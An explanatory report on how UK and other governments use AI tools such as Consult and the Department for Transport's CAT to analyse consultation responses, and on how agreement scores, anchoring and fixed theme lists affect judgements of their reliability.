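# Government use of AI to analyse more than people can read, and how its reliability is checked

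## What does it mean to analyse more than people can read?

Governments hold far more text, images and records than their staff can examine, and they increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to read, classify and monitor it. The tools range from language models that sort letters from the public to systems that screen government purchases for signs of fraud. People usually can't check all of the output, so officials need other reasons to rely on it.

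In 2025, the Independent Water Commission reviewed the regulation of the water industry in England and Wales. Its call for evidence put 73 questions to the public and the industry and drew over 50,000 responses. According to the government's announcement, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, the UK government's AI tool, Consult, sorted the responses into themes in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. The processing cost about half a penny per response. If 22 hours was the total working time, the experts had about 1.6 seconds per response, so they could have checked only part of the output.

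The Independent Water Commission (2025) counted 50,114 responses, of which 48,345 came through campaigns run by groups such as 38 Degrees and Surfers Against Sewage. The other 1,769 arrived through the Commission's online form, by email or by post. Some questions were closed, so their answers only needed counting, and 970 of the campaign responses followed a single template. Policy experts individually analysed the long, specialised submissions that water companies, regulators and charities sent in their own formats. Consult helped analyse the shorter free-text answers to the questionnaire, including answers to campaign surveys where the questions matched.

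### Volume, speed and consistency

Most obviously, a task can involve more text than the available staff can read. The UK government runs around 600 public consultations a year, some with more than 100,000 responses, according to *Consult Evaluation* (2025) by the Incubator for AI, the government team that developed Consult. The government estimates that manual analysis takes 75,000 working days a year, roughly the full-time work of 340 people. For a single large exercise, 30,000 responses occupy about 25 analysts for three months, including writing the report, according to an entry in the directory civictech.guide.

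These are limits of money and time more than of ability. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes a similar tool that has processed 200,000 responses, totalling over 8 million words. One person reading 240 words a minute would finish them in about 15 working weeks. The slow part is deciding which of a long list of themes each response mentions. "More than people can read" therefore tends to mean more than a department can pay people to read carefully before it has to make a decision. Before AI, departments either hired consultants, which the Incubator's project page, *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, estimates could cost up to £100,000 per consultation, or analysed only a sample of the responses.

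Speed is a separate matter from volume, because a team may be able to read everything but finish too late. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) reported in its 2025 transparency record for Consult that, in a test, the tool took three minutes to process a set of responses that took people six hours. Faster analysis saves money and brings the report forward in a consultation, but in fraud detection it can determine whether the result is useful at all, since a warning about a tender is most useful before anyone signs the contract.

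People also find it hard to apply one standard across a whole collection. In the same DSIT test, two policy advisers who had worked on the original consultation labelled 200 responses to each of three questions, and they agreed on the themes only 62% of the time. They also made procedural errors, such as skipping a response or putting a label in the wrong place, in 29 of 1,200 cases. Consult made no such errors, but a consistent tool can still be wrong. A person who misunderstands a phrase mislabels only the responses they read, while a tool may mislabel every response that contains it, which skews the totals in one direction. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems trained on text that these tools use to analyse responses, can also give different results when run again on the same text. The Department for Transport got better results by running several LLMs and assigning a theme only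 when a majority of them selected it.

Consistency across a collection also affects the list of themes. Analysts working by hand usually draw up this list from a sample, for which the Department for Transport's guidance recommends 100 to 200 responses. Consult draws its list from every response. If one respondent in a thousand makes a point, about fifty people will have made it in a collection of 50,000, but it has less than a one-in-five chance of appearing in a random sample of 200.

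### Judging one item and judging them all

In most government uses, a person could judge any single item, but there are too many items for people to read them all. A civil servant can read one answer about the advertising of unhealthy food and decide whether it raises the issue of freedom of choice. A clerk can compare one old property deed with the tool's reading of it.

An AI system is harder to check when no person can judge even one of its outputs. If a system gave strategic advice that rested on knowledge no available expert had, an examiner could not check it by drawing a hundred pieces of advice at random, because the examiner could not tell good advice from bad. When people can judge single items, they can label some of them, compare their labels with the AI's, and estimate how often the tool errs on the rest. The items that people have labelled for this purpose form a *reference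 set*, and nearly every evaluation of these tools depends on one.

The reference set is not fully reliable, because experts can legitimately disagree about what a piece of writing says. The Department for Transport's evaluators acknowledge this, adding that "ground truth is slippery in qualitative analysis". The Incubator for AI also accepts that a reviewer's label is not necessarily correct. It uses the disagreement between two reviewers as a benchmark and checks whether the tool does at least as well.

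Some judgements are also about the whole collection and cannot be made by checking individual items. Reading one response cannot show whether the list of themes leaves out something important, or whether listing themes was the right way to analyse the material. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) describes an experiment in which Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle used language models in four different ways to analyse 63 United Nations texts. They found no technical criterion for choosing among the four. A person could read 63 documents, so scale does not cause this difficulty, but a larger collection would make it harder to notice.

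### Assessment and monitoring

Governments use AI on this scale for assessments and monitoring. An *assessment* is a one-off analysis of a fixed body of material, such as all the responses to the Water Commission's call for evidence. *Monitoring* is the continuous analysis of incoming data to raise alerts for people to follow up.

Brazil's Alice system, an example of monitoring, analyses public procurement for risks of fraud, error and inefficiency. According to the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), it analysed nearly 191,000 acquisitions in 2023 and triggered 203 audits, which involved contracts worth the equivalent of €4.15 billion. The time to process an audit fell from 400 days to 8. There was about one audit for every 940 acquisitions, and auditors learn almost nothing from these audits about the remaining acquisitions, where any fraud that the system missed would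 be.

Assessments have the same blind spot, which leads to the central difficulty with all such tools. If people could check everything, they would not need the tool. They sometimes do read everything in a small collection. DSIT used the software behind Consult on a call for evidence that drew 800 responses, and the Incubator's summary in *Insights* records that staff identified the key themes faster but still had to read every response to write the full report. With 50,000 responses, a full check would be impossible or take as much work as the tool was meant to replace. Relying on the tool also raises a legal question. The transparency record for Consult lists, among its unresolved risks, the need for all responses to be "appropriately read and considered", and does not settle whether reading by a machine meets it.

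### How widely governments use such tools

Official surveys count every kind of AI, including chatbots and drafting aids, so they set an upper limit on the use of AI for mass analysis. The OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, found that 35 of the 36 member countries it surveyed use AI in at least one area of government. Germany and the United States did not take part. Between the 2023 and 2025 surveys, the share of countries using AI for internal processes rose from 70% to 86%, and the share using it in public services rose from 67% to 75%. Only 36% used it in policymaking, which includes consultation analysis, and 33% in oversight and accountability, which includes Alice. The OECD attributes these lower figures to higher stakes, more contestable judgements and a need for better data. Fifteen of the 36 countries use generative AI, which includes LLMs, to produce reports or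 summaries that inform decisions.

US federal agencies reported 3,611 AI use cases for 2025, of which 1,818 were deployed or in a pilot, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The uses include text identification, pattern recognition and summarisation. Global Government Forum reports a 105% rise from 1,757 cases in 2024, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports a 69% rise, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,130. Brookings also notes that agencies report their own cases and that some offices are unsure what to include. Part of the growth may come from clearer reporting rules. Where agencies gave the stage of development, nearly 60% of the cases were still in a pilot or had not reached deployment.

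The British tools are at a similar stage. The Department for Transport has used its tool on several live consultations. In September 2026 the Incubator was testing Consult on a few live consultations and could not take on new ones. It planned a wider release in 2027.

### Measuring agreement

Tools like Consult work in two main steps. *Theme generation* lists the points that the responses make, and *theme mapping* marks which of these themes appear in each response. Evaluators score the mapping by comparing it with a reference set. In a small example from the Incubator for AI, a reviewer reads one response and assigns it themes A, B and C, while the AI assigns only A and B.

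- *Precision* is the share of the items the AI flagged that it was right to flag. Both of its themes are on the reviewer's list, so precision is 2/2, or 1.
- *Recall* is the share of the items it should have flagged that it did flag. It found two of the reviewer's three themes, so recall is 2/3.
- The *F1 score* is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × precision × recall, divided by precision + recall. Here that is (4/3) ÷ (5/3), or 0.8.

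The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, which makes the score hard to inflate. Suppose the list held 20 themes and a tool assigned all of them to this response. Its recall would be 1 and its precision 3/20. The ordinary average would be 0.58, but the F1 score would be 0.26. F1 is also the same whichever side counts as correct, so evaluators can use it to compare two people as well as a person and a machine. The Incubator calculates F1 for each response and then averages the scores, so that long answers with many themes do not dominate. It drops responses to which neither side assigned a theme, because F1 is undefined for them.

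F1 ignores themes that neither side marked. Raw agreement, the share of all yes-or-no decisions on which two labellers match, counts them as matches, which raises the score because most themes are absent from most responses. Suppose the list has 20 themes, and the AI and the reviewer agree that A and B are present and 17 others are absent. They match on 19 of 20 decisions, or 95%, even though the AI missed one of the three themes the reviewer found. A tool that never marked any theme would score 85%.

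*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. The AI marks 10% of the themes as present and the reviewer marks 15%. If both had placed those marks at random, they would agree on "present" in 1.5% of cases (0.10 × 0.15) and on "absent" in 76.5% (0.90 × 0.85), for a total of 78%. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by the largest possible improvement over chance: (0.95 − 0.78) ÷ (1 − 0.78), or 0.77. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is the score of the tool that marks nothing. In practice, evaluators use the same arithmetic over many responses.

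The table keeps the two sets of labels fixed and changes only the number of themes on the list.

| Themes on the list | Raw agreement | F1 | Cohen's kappa | Raw agreement of a tool that marks nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 80% | 0.80 | 0.62 | 40% |
| 20 | 95% | 0.80 | 0.77 | 85% |
| 40 | 97.5% | 0.80 | 0.79 | 92.5% |

Adding themes that nobody mentions raises raw agreement without improving the tool. The Department for Transport reported raw agreement above 92% between its tool and human experts in two tests that had very different F1 scores. The F1 score was 0.75 in a *blind evaluation*, in which people labelled the responses without seeing the AI's output, and 0.93 in a *non-blind evaluation*, in which people started from the AI's output and corrected it.

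Evaluators often also report a stricter measure called exact match, which is the share of responses for which both sides chose exactly the same set of themes. The AI in the example scores 0 on this measure because it missed theme C, yet the same answer scores 0.8 on F1 and 95% on raw agreement. Comparing percentages from different evaluations therefore means little until it is clear which measure each one used.

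## How well do AI tools analyse public consultations?

British officials have published detailed evaluations of two such tools, Consult and the Department for Transport's Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT). In most of the tests, the tools assigned themes about as consistently as people did. The evaluators also report that the tools' choices matched people's choices more closely than people's choices matched each other, but that result depends on how they ran the comparison and which people took part.

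### How Consult works

Consult uses topic modelling, which groups texts by subject, to find recurring points in all the responses to a question. It condenses the resulting long list of candidate themes into a shorter one, with example responses for each theme. Officials review the themes before Consult uses them, a step the Incubator for AI calls theme sign-off.

The Incubator first tried the current form of sign-off on a Scottish Government consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Policy staff read both lists and the examples, then discussed changes as a group. They could merge or split themes, add new ones, and rewrite names and descriptions. An AI engineer made the changes, using Consult to keep the wording neutral and find new examples. The group repeated the process until everyone accepted the list. The staff split one theme, about all protected characteristics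 (attributes such as age and disability that British equality law covers), into a separate theme for each characteristic because they needed that detail for upcoming decisions.

The staff found this work slow and demanding. Three examples per theme were too few to judge whether a theme was sound, so the Incubator raised the number to ten. Nobody could edit the list after sign-off, so the staff felt it had to be perfect. After checking the mapping, they concluded that they had changed the AI's themes too much and that the long list had already contained most of the points they later found missing. In a later evaluation for the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), officials chose their themes from the long list.

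After sign-off, an LLM matches every response to the themes. A dashboard shows how often each theme appears and lets officials open the responses behind each count. In the evaluations, reviewers saw one response at a time next to the list of themes, with Consult's choices already ticked, and changed any ticks they disagreed with.

### How the CAT works

The Department for Transport developed the CAT with The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Version 1.0 runs on Google's Gemini models. Users give it background on the consultation and define key terms that the models may not otherwise interpret correctly.

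To generate themes, the CAT shuffles the responses, divides them into batches and has a model list the themes in each batch. It repeats this several times with all the responses in a new order, because models can overlook material depending on where it appears in a long text, and shuffling evens out that effect. The repeated passes produce many near-duplicate themes, which further model calls merge into a single list with a title and description for each theme.

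The CAT also lists "golden insights", points that only a few people made but that could be important for policy. Users can read a short explanation of why the model proposed or merged each theme. They can also ask for separate lists for different groups, such as supporters and opponents of a proposal.

Officials then read a random sample of responses and compare them with the list. They remove unimportant themes, merge overlapping ones, split broad ones, rewrite unclear descriptions and add anything the CAT missed. In the Scottish trial, staff instead signed off themes using examples that Consult had picked for each one. Such examples help an official judge whether a theme is real, but they are unlikely to reveal a point that no theme covers, which a large enough random sample can do.

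Once officials have approved the list, the CAT maps the themes by majority vote among several models.

### Three evaluations of Consult

The Scottish consultation drew about 2,000 responses. Six policy experts divided them up, so only one person checked each response. Consult scored an F1 of 0.76 against their corrected labels, and the experts left its themes unchanged for 60% of responses. The Incubator for AI says an F1 of 0.76 is generally considered good, citing online guides. But what counts as a good score varies between tasks, because some material is harder to label consistently.

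A better benchmark is how closely two people agree on the same material, but the Scottish study had no second reviewer. The Incubator instead cited an earlier test of Consult, in which agreement between two reviewers scored 0.81. By that standard, Consult did slightly worse than people.

The Scottish reviewers also added the label "Other" to 14% of responses. They mostly used it for points missing from the list of themes, though some used it to record general opposition or because they had overlooked an existing theme. Consult could use the same label, but did so only 47 times, compared with the reviewers' 793. Officials therefore can't count on Consult to flag gaps in the list during mapping.

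The evaluators compared Consult with two groups of experts on a sample of responses to the Independent Water Commission's call for evidence. *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult scored 0.79 against one group and 0.82 against the other, while the groups scored 0.74 against each other. The announcement gave more prominence to a different comparison, in which Consult agreed with one or both groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time.

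The two percentages are not comparable because Consult had two chances to match and each group had only one. *Insights* reports that reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 64% to 69% of responses. If these are the figures for the two groups, both groups kept Consult's themes for about half of the responses (64 + 69 − 83 = 50).

These figures also show how each group would have done with two chances to match, one against Consult and one against the other group. The group that matched Consult on 64% of responses would have scored 69% (64 + 55 − 50), and the group that matched it on 69% would have scored 74% (69 + 55 − 50). Consult's rate is still higher, at 83%, but by 9 to 14 percentage points instead of 28.

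The largest evaluation used a DWP consultation on health and disability benefits. The Incubator for AI had 125 people check Consult's labels for 87,738 responses to 17 questions. Two people separately checked each of 1,000 responses per question, and policy experts then gave further feedback on the themes. One person checked each of the remaining 70,738 responses.

In the double-review phase, the two reviewers scored an F1 of 0.710 against each other and chose identical themes for 65% of responses. In the single-review phase, Consult scored an F1 of 0.816 against the reviewers, who left its themes unchanged for 73% of responses. Reviewers marked 4.5% of responses "None of the above", meaning they made a point that was not on the list of themes. The Incubator takes this low figure as a sign that the list covered all the common themes.

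DWP had to start the evaluation before the consultation closed, so later responses could have raised points that the themes did not cover. After the closing date, one reviewer therefore checked Consult's labels for 200 responses to each question. Consult scored 0.849, so there was no sign that its performance had worsened.

### Blind and non-blind tests of the CAT

All three Consult evaluations were non-blind, meaning that reviewers saw the tool's labels and corrected them. This saves time and shows how the tool performs in normal use, but it exposes reviewers to *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to an answer they have already seen. If a sentence is vague, a reviewer may keep a label they would not have added themselves. The corrected labels then resemble the tool's partly because the reviewer saw the tool's labels first.

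The Department for Transport ran both blind and non-blind tests of the CAT. The blind tests covered about 9,100 responses to 11 questions. In the non-blind tests, officials reviewed the CAT's themes for 32 questions from live consultations. They also reviewed which themes it had assigned to 720 responses to seven of those questions.

| Task | Measure | Blind | Non-blind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
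| Theme generation | Recall | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Theme generation | Precision | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Theme generation | F1 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Theme mapping | Recall | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Theme mapping | Precision | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Theme mapping | F1 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

Precision differs most between the two designs. In the blind test of theme generation, half of the CAT's themes matched nothing on the people's list when a language model compared the two lists. The Department says people may have missed some of these themes or considered them too minor to list, and the CAT may have made some up, but it did not measure how much each explanation contributed. In the live consultations, officials kept about nine in ten of the CAT's themes. People may find a theme reasonable when they see it, even if they would not have listed it themselves.

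Anchoring may not explain the whole gap, because the two designs used different data and the Department improved the CAT and upgraded its models before some of the live consultations. The government's call for ideas on an integrated national transport strategy allows a closer comparison, because both designs used questions from it. The CAT found an average of 75% of the people's themes on three questions in the blind test, and 84% across 19 questions in the live one.

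Recall in the live tests also depends on officials noticing which themes the CAT missed, so it could be 100% even if both overlooked a theme. The result is more convincing for a call for evidence about ports, where officials read all of the responses, about 34 per question, and added no main themes. In a survey of residents of Kharkiv, in Ukraine, officials kept all ten of the CAT's themes and added three.

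The 75% recall in the blind test is hard to judge without a human score to compare it with. The Department's evaluators found no study in which separate teams of researchers had drawn up themes from the same data and compared their lists. Two careful teams might choose quite different lists, since they have to decide how broad to make each theme and which points deserve one.

The Department also tried combining language models with clustering, in which an algorithm groups similar statements and a model then names each group. One version reached a recall of 0.81 and a precision of 0.77 when generating themes, both higher than the final tool's blind scores. The Department ran these tests early in development and does not say which data it used, so the figures may not be comparable. It chose to use language models alone because their recall was more consistent, they made it easier to add features,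 and they were likely to improve as AI companies released better models.

In the blind test of mapping, people had already written the themes, and the CAT only had to assign them to responses. It found 90% of the themes people had marked, but also added many they had not. Its F1 score ranged from 0.62 to 0.90 depending on the question. Reviewers of the live consultations noticed similar errors. The CAT sometimes inferred too much from a response and occasionally misjudged the respondent's attitude.

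Because people wrote these themes, the mapping score does not reflect errors in generating themes. If the CAT leaves a theme off the list, it can't assign that theme to any response. The Department cites an experiment by Francis and colleagues (2024) in which a language model generated themes and then mapped responses to them. When this was compared with people's mapping of their own themes, the highest F1 score was 0.45. This is a strong reason for officials to review the list before mapping starts.

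Even the blind scores may be somewhat too high, because the developers tested changes to the CAT on the same datasets and may have chosen changes that suited those particular questions. The Department acknowledges this risk but argues that the variety of the datasets reduces it.

### Do the tools agree with people more than people agree with each other?

The Incubator for AI concludes from the DWP study that Consult maps themes at least as well as a human process. Its main evidence is that Consult's F1 score against reviewers, 0.816, was higher than the reviewers' score against each other, 0.710. But both reviewers started from Consult's labels, which makes such a result likely even if the labels are poor. The same result would be strong evidence if the reviewers had labelled the responses from scratch.

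To see why, suppose two reviewers accept Consult's labels without reading them, except that each accidentally changes the labels on a random 5% of responses. Consult would match each reviewer on 95% of responses, but the reviewers would match each other on only about 90%, because a change by either would usually create a difference. Consult would appear to agree with people better than they agree with each other, however bad its labels were.

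The real reviewers made considered changes, but the same arithmetic applies. If each left 73% of responses unchanged, as in the single-review phase, and their changes were independent, both would have left about 53% unchanged (0.73 × 0.73). Both would have changed about 7% (0.27 × 0.27). Even if they made the same change to every one of those, they would match on only about 61% of responses.

In fact the reviewers matched each other on 65%, still below the 73% on which they matched Consult. The 65% suggests that they tended to leave the labels on the same responses unchanged, perhaps because some were easy to label. They could have matched each other more often than they matched Consult only by making identical changes to many responses.

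The comparison still suggests that many of the changes reflected differences between individual reviewers. If Consult had made many obvious errors, both reviewers would probably have corrected them in the same way, and so agreed with each other more than with Consult. The comparison does not show what the reviewers would have chosen without seeing Consult's labels.

A second problem with the comparison is that the two scores come from different phases, and experts gave more feedback on the themes in between. A separate test in the same study, on responses from a campaign website, shows how much scores can change between phases. In the double-review phase, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against the two reviewers, who scored about 0.48 against each other. In the single-review phase, Consult scored about 0.86.

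Consult's campaign score was slightly below people's within the double-review phase. Comparing the scores across phases, as the main study did, would put Consult far ahead, by 0.86 to 0.48. The Incubator concludes that Consult matches human agreement and may surpass it, but does not explain why Consult's score rose so much. Clearer themes could have made the responses easier to label, in which case two people would also have agreed more closely. Nobody measured this, because only one person checked each response in the single-review phase. The low scores in the double-review phase do show that reviewers were willing to change Consult's labels extensively.

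The CAT's blind tests provide a fairer comparison, because people and the tool labelled the responses separately. The Department for Transport reports that the CAT generally agreed with people as much as people agreed with each other, or more. The comparison covered ten questions, but for eight of them the people were crowd workers, whom the developers recruited online and trained for the task. Those eight questions account for 8,498 of the 8,598 responses.

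| Material | Who labelled it | Responses | Kappa between people | Kappa between the CAT and people | Design for the CAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eight research questions | Crowd workers | 8,498 | 0.34 to 0.54 | 0.37 to 0.56 | Blind |
| One transport strategy question | Trained researchers | 50 | 0.77 | 0.60 | Blind |
| Kharkiv survey | Trained researchers | 50 | 0.75 | 0.92 | Non-blind |

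On all eight questions, the CAT agreed with crowd workers slightly more than they agreed with each other, by 0.02 to 0.05 on Fleiss's kappa, a version of the measure for more than two labellers. This is reasonable evidence that the CAT is at least as reliable as a typical crowd worker, but crowd workers may be a low standard. The Department cites a study by Gilardi and colleagues (2023) in which crowd workers chose the same label about 56% of the time and trained annotators about 79%.

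Whether a tool agrees with people as often as they agree with each other depends partly on who those people are. Suppose a tool is right on 85% of yes-or-no decisions and everyone's errors are independent. Two crowd workers who are each right 80% of the time would agree with each other on 68% of decisions, and the tool would agree with either of them on 71%. Two experts who are each right 95% of the time would agree with each other on about 90%, but the tool would agree with either of them on only about 82%.

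In the only blind comparison with trained researchers, the CAT agreed with the researchers less than they agreed with each other. Two researchers built a list of themes from 50 responses to a question from the transport strategy consultation, then separately labelled the next 50. Their kappa was 0.77, while the CAT's kappa with the human labels was 0.60. The sample was small and covered only one question, and the researchers had an advantage because they had developed the list together. They also seem to have measured their agreement on detailed codes, before merging these into broader themes, so the two scores may not be strictly comparable.

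To save time on two other questions from that consultation, one of the same researchers labelled all 200 responses to each question and the other reviewed 10% of the labels. Their agreement was 0.99, apparently also measured by kappa. No AI was involved, yet this was much higher than their agreement when they worked separately. The questions differed, so the method may not explain the whole increase, but the result illustrates how agreement scores can be very high when the checker sees the original labels.

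In a blind comparison on those two questions, the CAT's kappas were 0.83 and 0.90, higher than the 0.77 for agreement between researchers on the other question. The CAT can therefore come close to a trained researcher's labels on some questions. But the evaluators have only this one small blind comparison, so it is still unknown whether the CAT generally agrees with researchers as well as they agree with each other.

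For the Kharkiv survey, the researchers agreed with each other about as well as on the transport strategy question, with a kappa of 0.75. The CAT scored higher than the researchers, at 0.92, whereas it had scored lower than them on the transport strategy question. But its Kharkiv score was measured against labels that people had produced by correcting its output, so anchoring may have raised it.

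### Do the disagreements change the findings?

Both teams argue that a consultation report can be sound even if some individual labels are wrong. People choose whether to respond to a consultation, so the share of respondents who mention a theme doesn't show how common that view is among the public. The Department for Transport's guidance therefore advises officials to describe a view as dominant, for example, instead of giving an exact percentage. It matters more that the tool and the reviewers rank the themes in roughly the same order.

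In the DWP study, the Incubator for AI ranked 140 themes by how often they appeared, leaving out those found in fewer than 5% of responses to a question. The reviewers' corrections moved themes by half a place on average, and none by more than three places. In the Scottish study, at most one theme per question moved more than two places, although some moved as many as five.

Even a move of one place in the ranking of themes can change the main finding. For one Scottish question, Consult assigned its most common theme to 318 responses and the next to 277. After reviewers corrected the assignments, the totals were 250 and 329, so the two themes swapped places. The reviewers had removed Consult's top theme from 84 of the 318 responses, about a quarter. If they were right, an uncorrected report would have put the wrong theme first. The Incubator for AI describes the top three as unchanged, which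 is true of the themes but not of their order.

These rankings also come from non-blind evaluations, so anchoring may have kept the reviewers' order close to Consult's. The CAT's blind tests provide more independent evidence. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.86 and was at least 0.80 for nine of the 11 questions. It was lowest, at 0.51, for the transport strategy question on which the researchers had outperformed the CAT. Many of that question's themes were almost equally common, so a few different labels could change their order.

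Such near-ties also occur in published reports. The Independent Water Commission received 361 written answers from people who had chosen "other" as their first priority for the water system. The third, fourth and fifth most common themes appeared in 11%, 10% and 9% of these answers. One percentage point is about four answers, so a few labelling errors could have changed the order. The most common theme, nationalisation, was less likely to be misranked, because it appeared in 19% of answers and the next theme in 16%.

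The evaluators also note that a low score may partly reflect problems with the reference set. When the Department for Transport tested the CAT on past consultations, for example, some of the original analysts had used very broad themes, such as general benefits, where the CAT identified specific ones. The lists could differ even if both were reasonable. But an unreliable reference set also makes high scores harder to interpret, including those that seem to show a tool performing better than people.

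The choice of score matters most when a department decides how much checking to do. The Department for Transport requires officials to review the CAT's themes but lets them skip a formal check of its mapping, partly because of its strong evaluation results. If nobody corrects the mapping, the blind F1 score of 0.75 is a better guide to its quality than the non-blind 0.93. A department could get a more relevant estimate by having two trained people separately label a sample of its own consultation responses before seeing the tool's output.

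## What can a good agreement score miss?

An agreement score sums up thousands of decisions in one number. Two tools can have nearly the same score but make different mistakes, which would give officials different accounts of what the public wrote. The score also depends on what evaluators choose to measure. It is fairly easy to mark whether a letter supports a proposal, but officials also need to know the writer's reasons, which are harder to mark.

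### Equal accuracy, different themes

Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, compared four LLMs on 1,260 public comments about a US Department of Agriculture rule. The rule set minimum stocking requirements for shops in SNAP, the federal programme that helps people on low incomes buy food. It affected about 260,000 retailers and 47 million recipients.

Each model had to decide whether a comment supported or opposed the rule and name its main argument in one or two words, without a list of themes to choose from. The researchers worded the instructions in five ways. One version was minimal, one used headings and bullet points, one swapped in synonyms, one told the model to act as a senior policy analyst, and one added detailed explanations and examples. They compared the models' support-or-oppose answers with their own labels for 150 comments.

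| Model | Accuracy on support or opposition | Average number of themes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.7% | 237 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.5% | 232 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.3% | 162 |
| Mistral Medium | 95.6% | 137 |

Accuracy differs by only four or five of the 150 comments between the best and worst models, so the models perform about equally well on this test. But GPT-5.4 produced 100 more themes than Mistral on average. The models also spread the comments differently across their themes, which the researchers measured with Shannon entropy. Entropy rises when there are more themes and when the comments are spread more evenly among them. Gemini's average of 6.0 bits is what 64 equally common themes would give, while Mistral's 5.16 bits corresponds to about 36. An official who read only Mistral's output would see fewer, larger concerns in the comments.

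The researchers compared the lists themselves using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of themes on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It averaged 0.13 between runs of the same model with different instructions, and 0.03 between different models. For two lists of 200 themes each, those scores would mean about 46 and 12 shared themes, respectively. The choice of model therefore mattered more than the wording of the instructions, although even a single model repeated less than a quarter of its themes when the wording changed. Some of that variation may be random, because each model ran only once with each wording.

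This measure compares the wording of labels rather than their meaning, so it counts "food access" and "accessibility" as two unrelated themes. One of the paper's examples of deep disagreement is a comment that the models labelled "reduced access", "access loss", "access concerns" and "food access", among other variants. Most officials would probably treat these as one point. Najera and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They still found differences between the models when they grouped labels by meaning for a smaller set of comments, but they describe this as only a partial control.

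Consult and the CAT both condense their candidate themes before officials review them. The counts of 137 and 237 therefore describe raw output, and a department's final lists would differ by much less.

### What a fixed list of themes hides

In a second test, the models had to choose from a list of 17 themes. Experts had drawn up the list from 303 of the comments for an earlier study of the same consultation. Each model ran ten times, and the researchers used the theme it chose most often for each comment.

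| How the four models' answers compared | Models named their own themes | Models used the experts' list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All four gave the same theme | 1.4% | 29.9% |
| They gave two different themes | 13.9% | 49.0% |
| They gave three or four different themes | 78.3% | 12.4% |
| They disagreed on support or opposition | 6.3% | 8.7% |

These percentages depend heavily on a few texts, because 475 of the 1,260 comments were near-copies of nine campaign letters. A disagreement about one letter could count about 50 times.

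Much of the increase in agreement comes from the format. The models had to copy the labels exactly, so they could no longer differ in wording. Choosing among 17 options also leaves less room for disagreement than a free choice.

The list also forced the models to drop some arguments. If a comment fitted several themes, the models had to pick the one the writer emphasised most. Suppose a shopkeeper writes that fresh vegetables would spoil on the shelf, and that small shops would leave the programme and their customers would have nowhere nearby to buy food. The list has separate themes for perishable goods and reduced access to food, but the comment can count towards only one. If all four models choose perishable goods, they agree perfectly, but the point about access is left out of the totals. For this reason, Najera and colleagues argue that the list suppresses deep disagreement without resolving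 it.

The models' accuracy on themes supports this argument. With the experts' list, they were still right about support or opposition for 91% to 93% of the 150 comments, but they chose the same theme as the researchers for only 70% (Gemini), 63% (GPT-5.4), 55% (Llama) and 41% (Mistral). Mistral scored highest on support and opposition in the first test, so a department that chose its model by that measure would have picked the worst of the four at identifying themes.

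Some of these mismatches may come from the list, which has separate themes for "food access" and "access to healthy food", and for nutrition, health and the relationship between the two. When themes are this similar, one researcher's choice may be no better than a model's.

A fixed list can still suit a narrow question. If a department only wants to know how many people mentioned the cost to shops, defining that theme precisely will make the count more reliable. The higher agreement is not evidence, though, that the list covers what people wrote. Consult and the CAT can give one response several themes, which avoids the forced choice, but they too depend on a list that may leave something out.

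### Who decides which themes exist?

The researchers also examined how people and models revise their labels after seeing those of others. They chose 40 comments, ten from each row of the table above. The four models and one person first labelled the comments separately. Each model then saw the labels from all four models and could revise its own. The person saw the models' labels from both rounds and could also revise theirs.

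GPT-5.4 and Gemini each changed nine labels, always to a reading from the first round. Llama and Mistral each changed 17. The person changed 21, adopting a model's reading in 12 cases and writing a new one in nine. Seeing other labels did not always bring the readings closer together. For one short comment about "food deserts", areas where fresh food is hard to buy, the number of distinct readings rose from two to four.

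In some cases the human reader noticed something that all the models missed. A trainee dietitian in rural Wisconsin wrote about families who relied on small local shops. All the models labelled this comment as being about access or nutrition. The human reader took it as a warning that the rule would make food insecurity worse, and kept that label after seeing the models' labels.

The study did not measure which labels were better, so the 12 labels that moved towards the models could be improvements or the result of anchoring. *The LLM Effect* (2024) reports that suggestions from LLMs can make expert annotators much faster but can also anchor them to those suggestions. In that paper, the models' lists of topics overlapped considerably with people's lists but missed some topics specific to particular documents.

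The number of new readings also depends on which labels are treated as the same. Software sorted 150 different labels into 52 groups by similarity, and the researchers then merged these by hand into 34. Merging by hand reduced the share of Llama's second-round labels that counted as new readings from half to 30%.

Turobov and Coyle met the same problem in their study of 63 United Nations documents on AI, which Leam describes. They analysed the documents in four ways:

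- Five experts read the documents by hand. They noticed assumptions and relationships that the texts left implicit, which the models missed.
- A statistical topic model, which looks for words that tend to occur together, produced 14 rough topics. It was cheap, but supplied no quotations that a reader could check.
- A customised version of GPT-4 followed a written protocol and produced 713 detailed labels, each with a quotation. The researchers built 12 themes from them.
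- A script sent each document to a GPT model separately. This produced 473 detailed labels and 57 overlapping themes, which two further rounds of merging reduced to nine.

All four methods found the same core subjects, such as human rights, security and international cooperation, but differed in how finely they divided them and how much evidence they gave for each theme. The script came closest to full automation, but the researchers still had to write the rules for merging 57 themes into nine. Turobov and Coyle conclude that whoever writes such rules decides which themes exist, and that a better model would not remove that decision.

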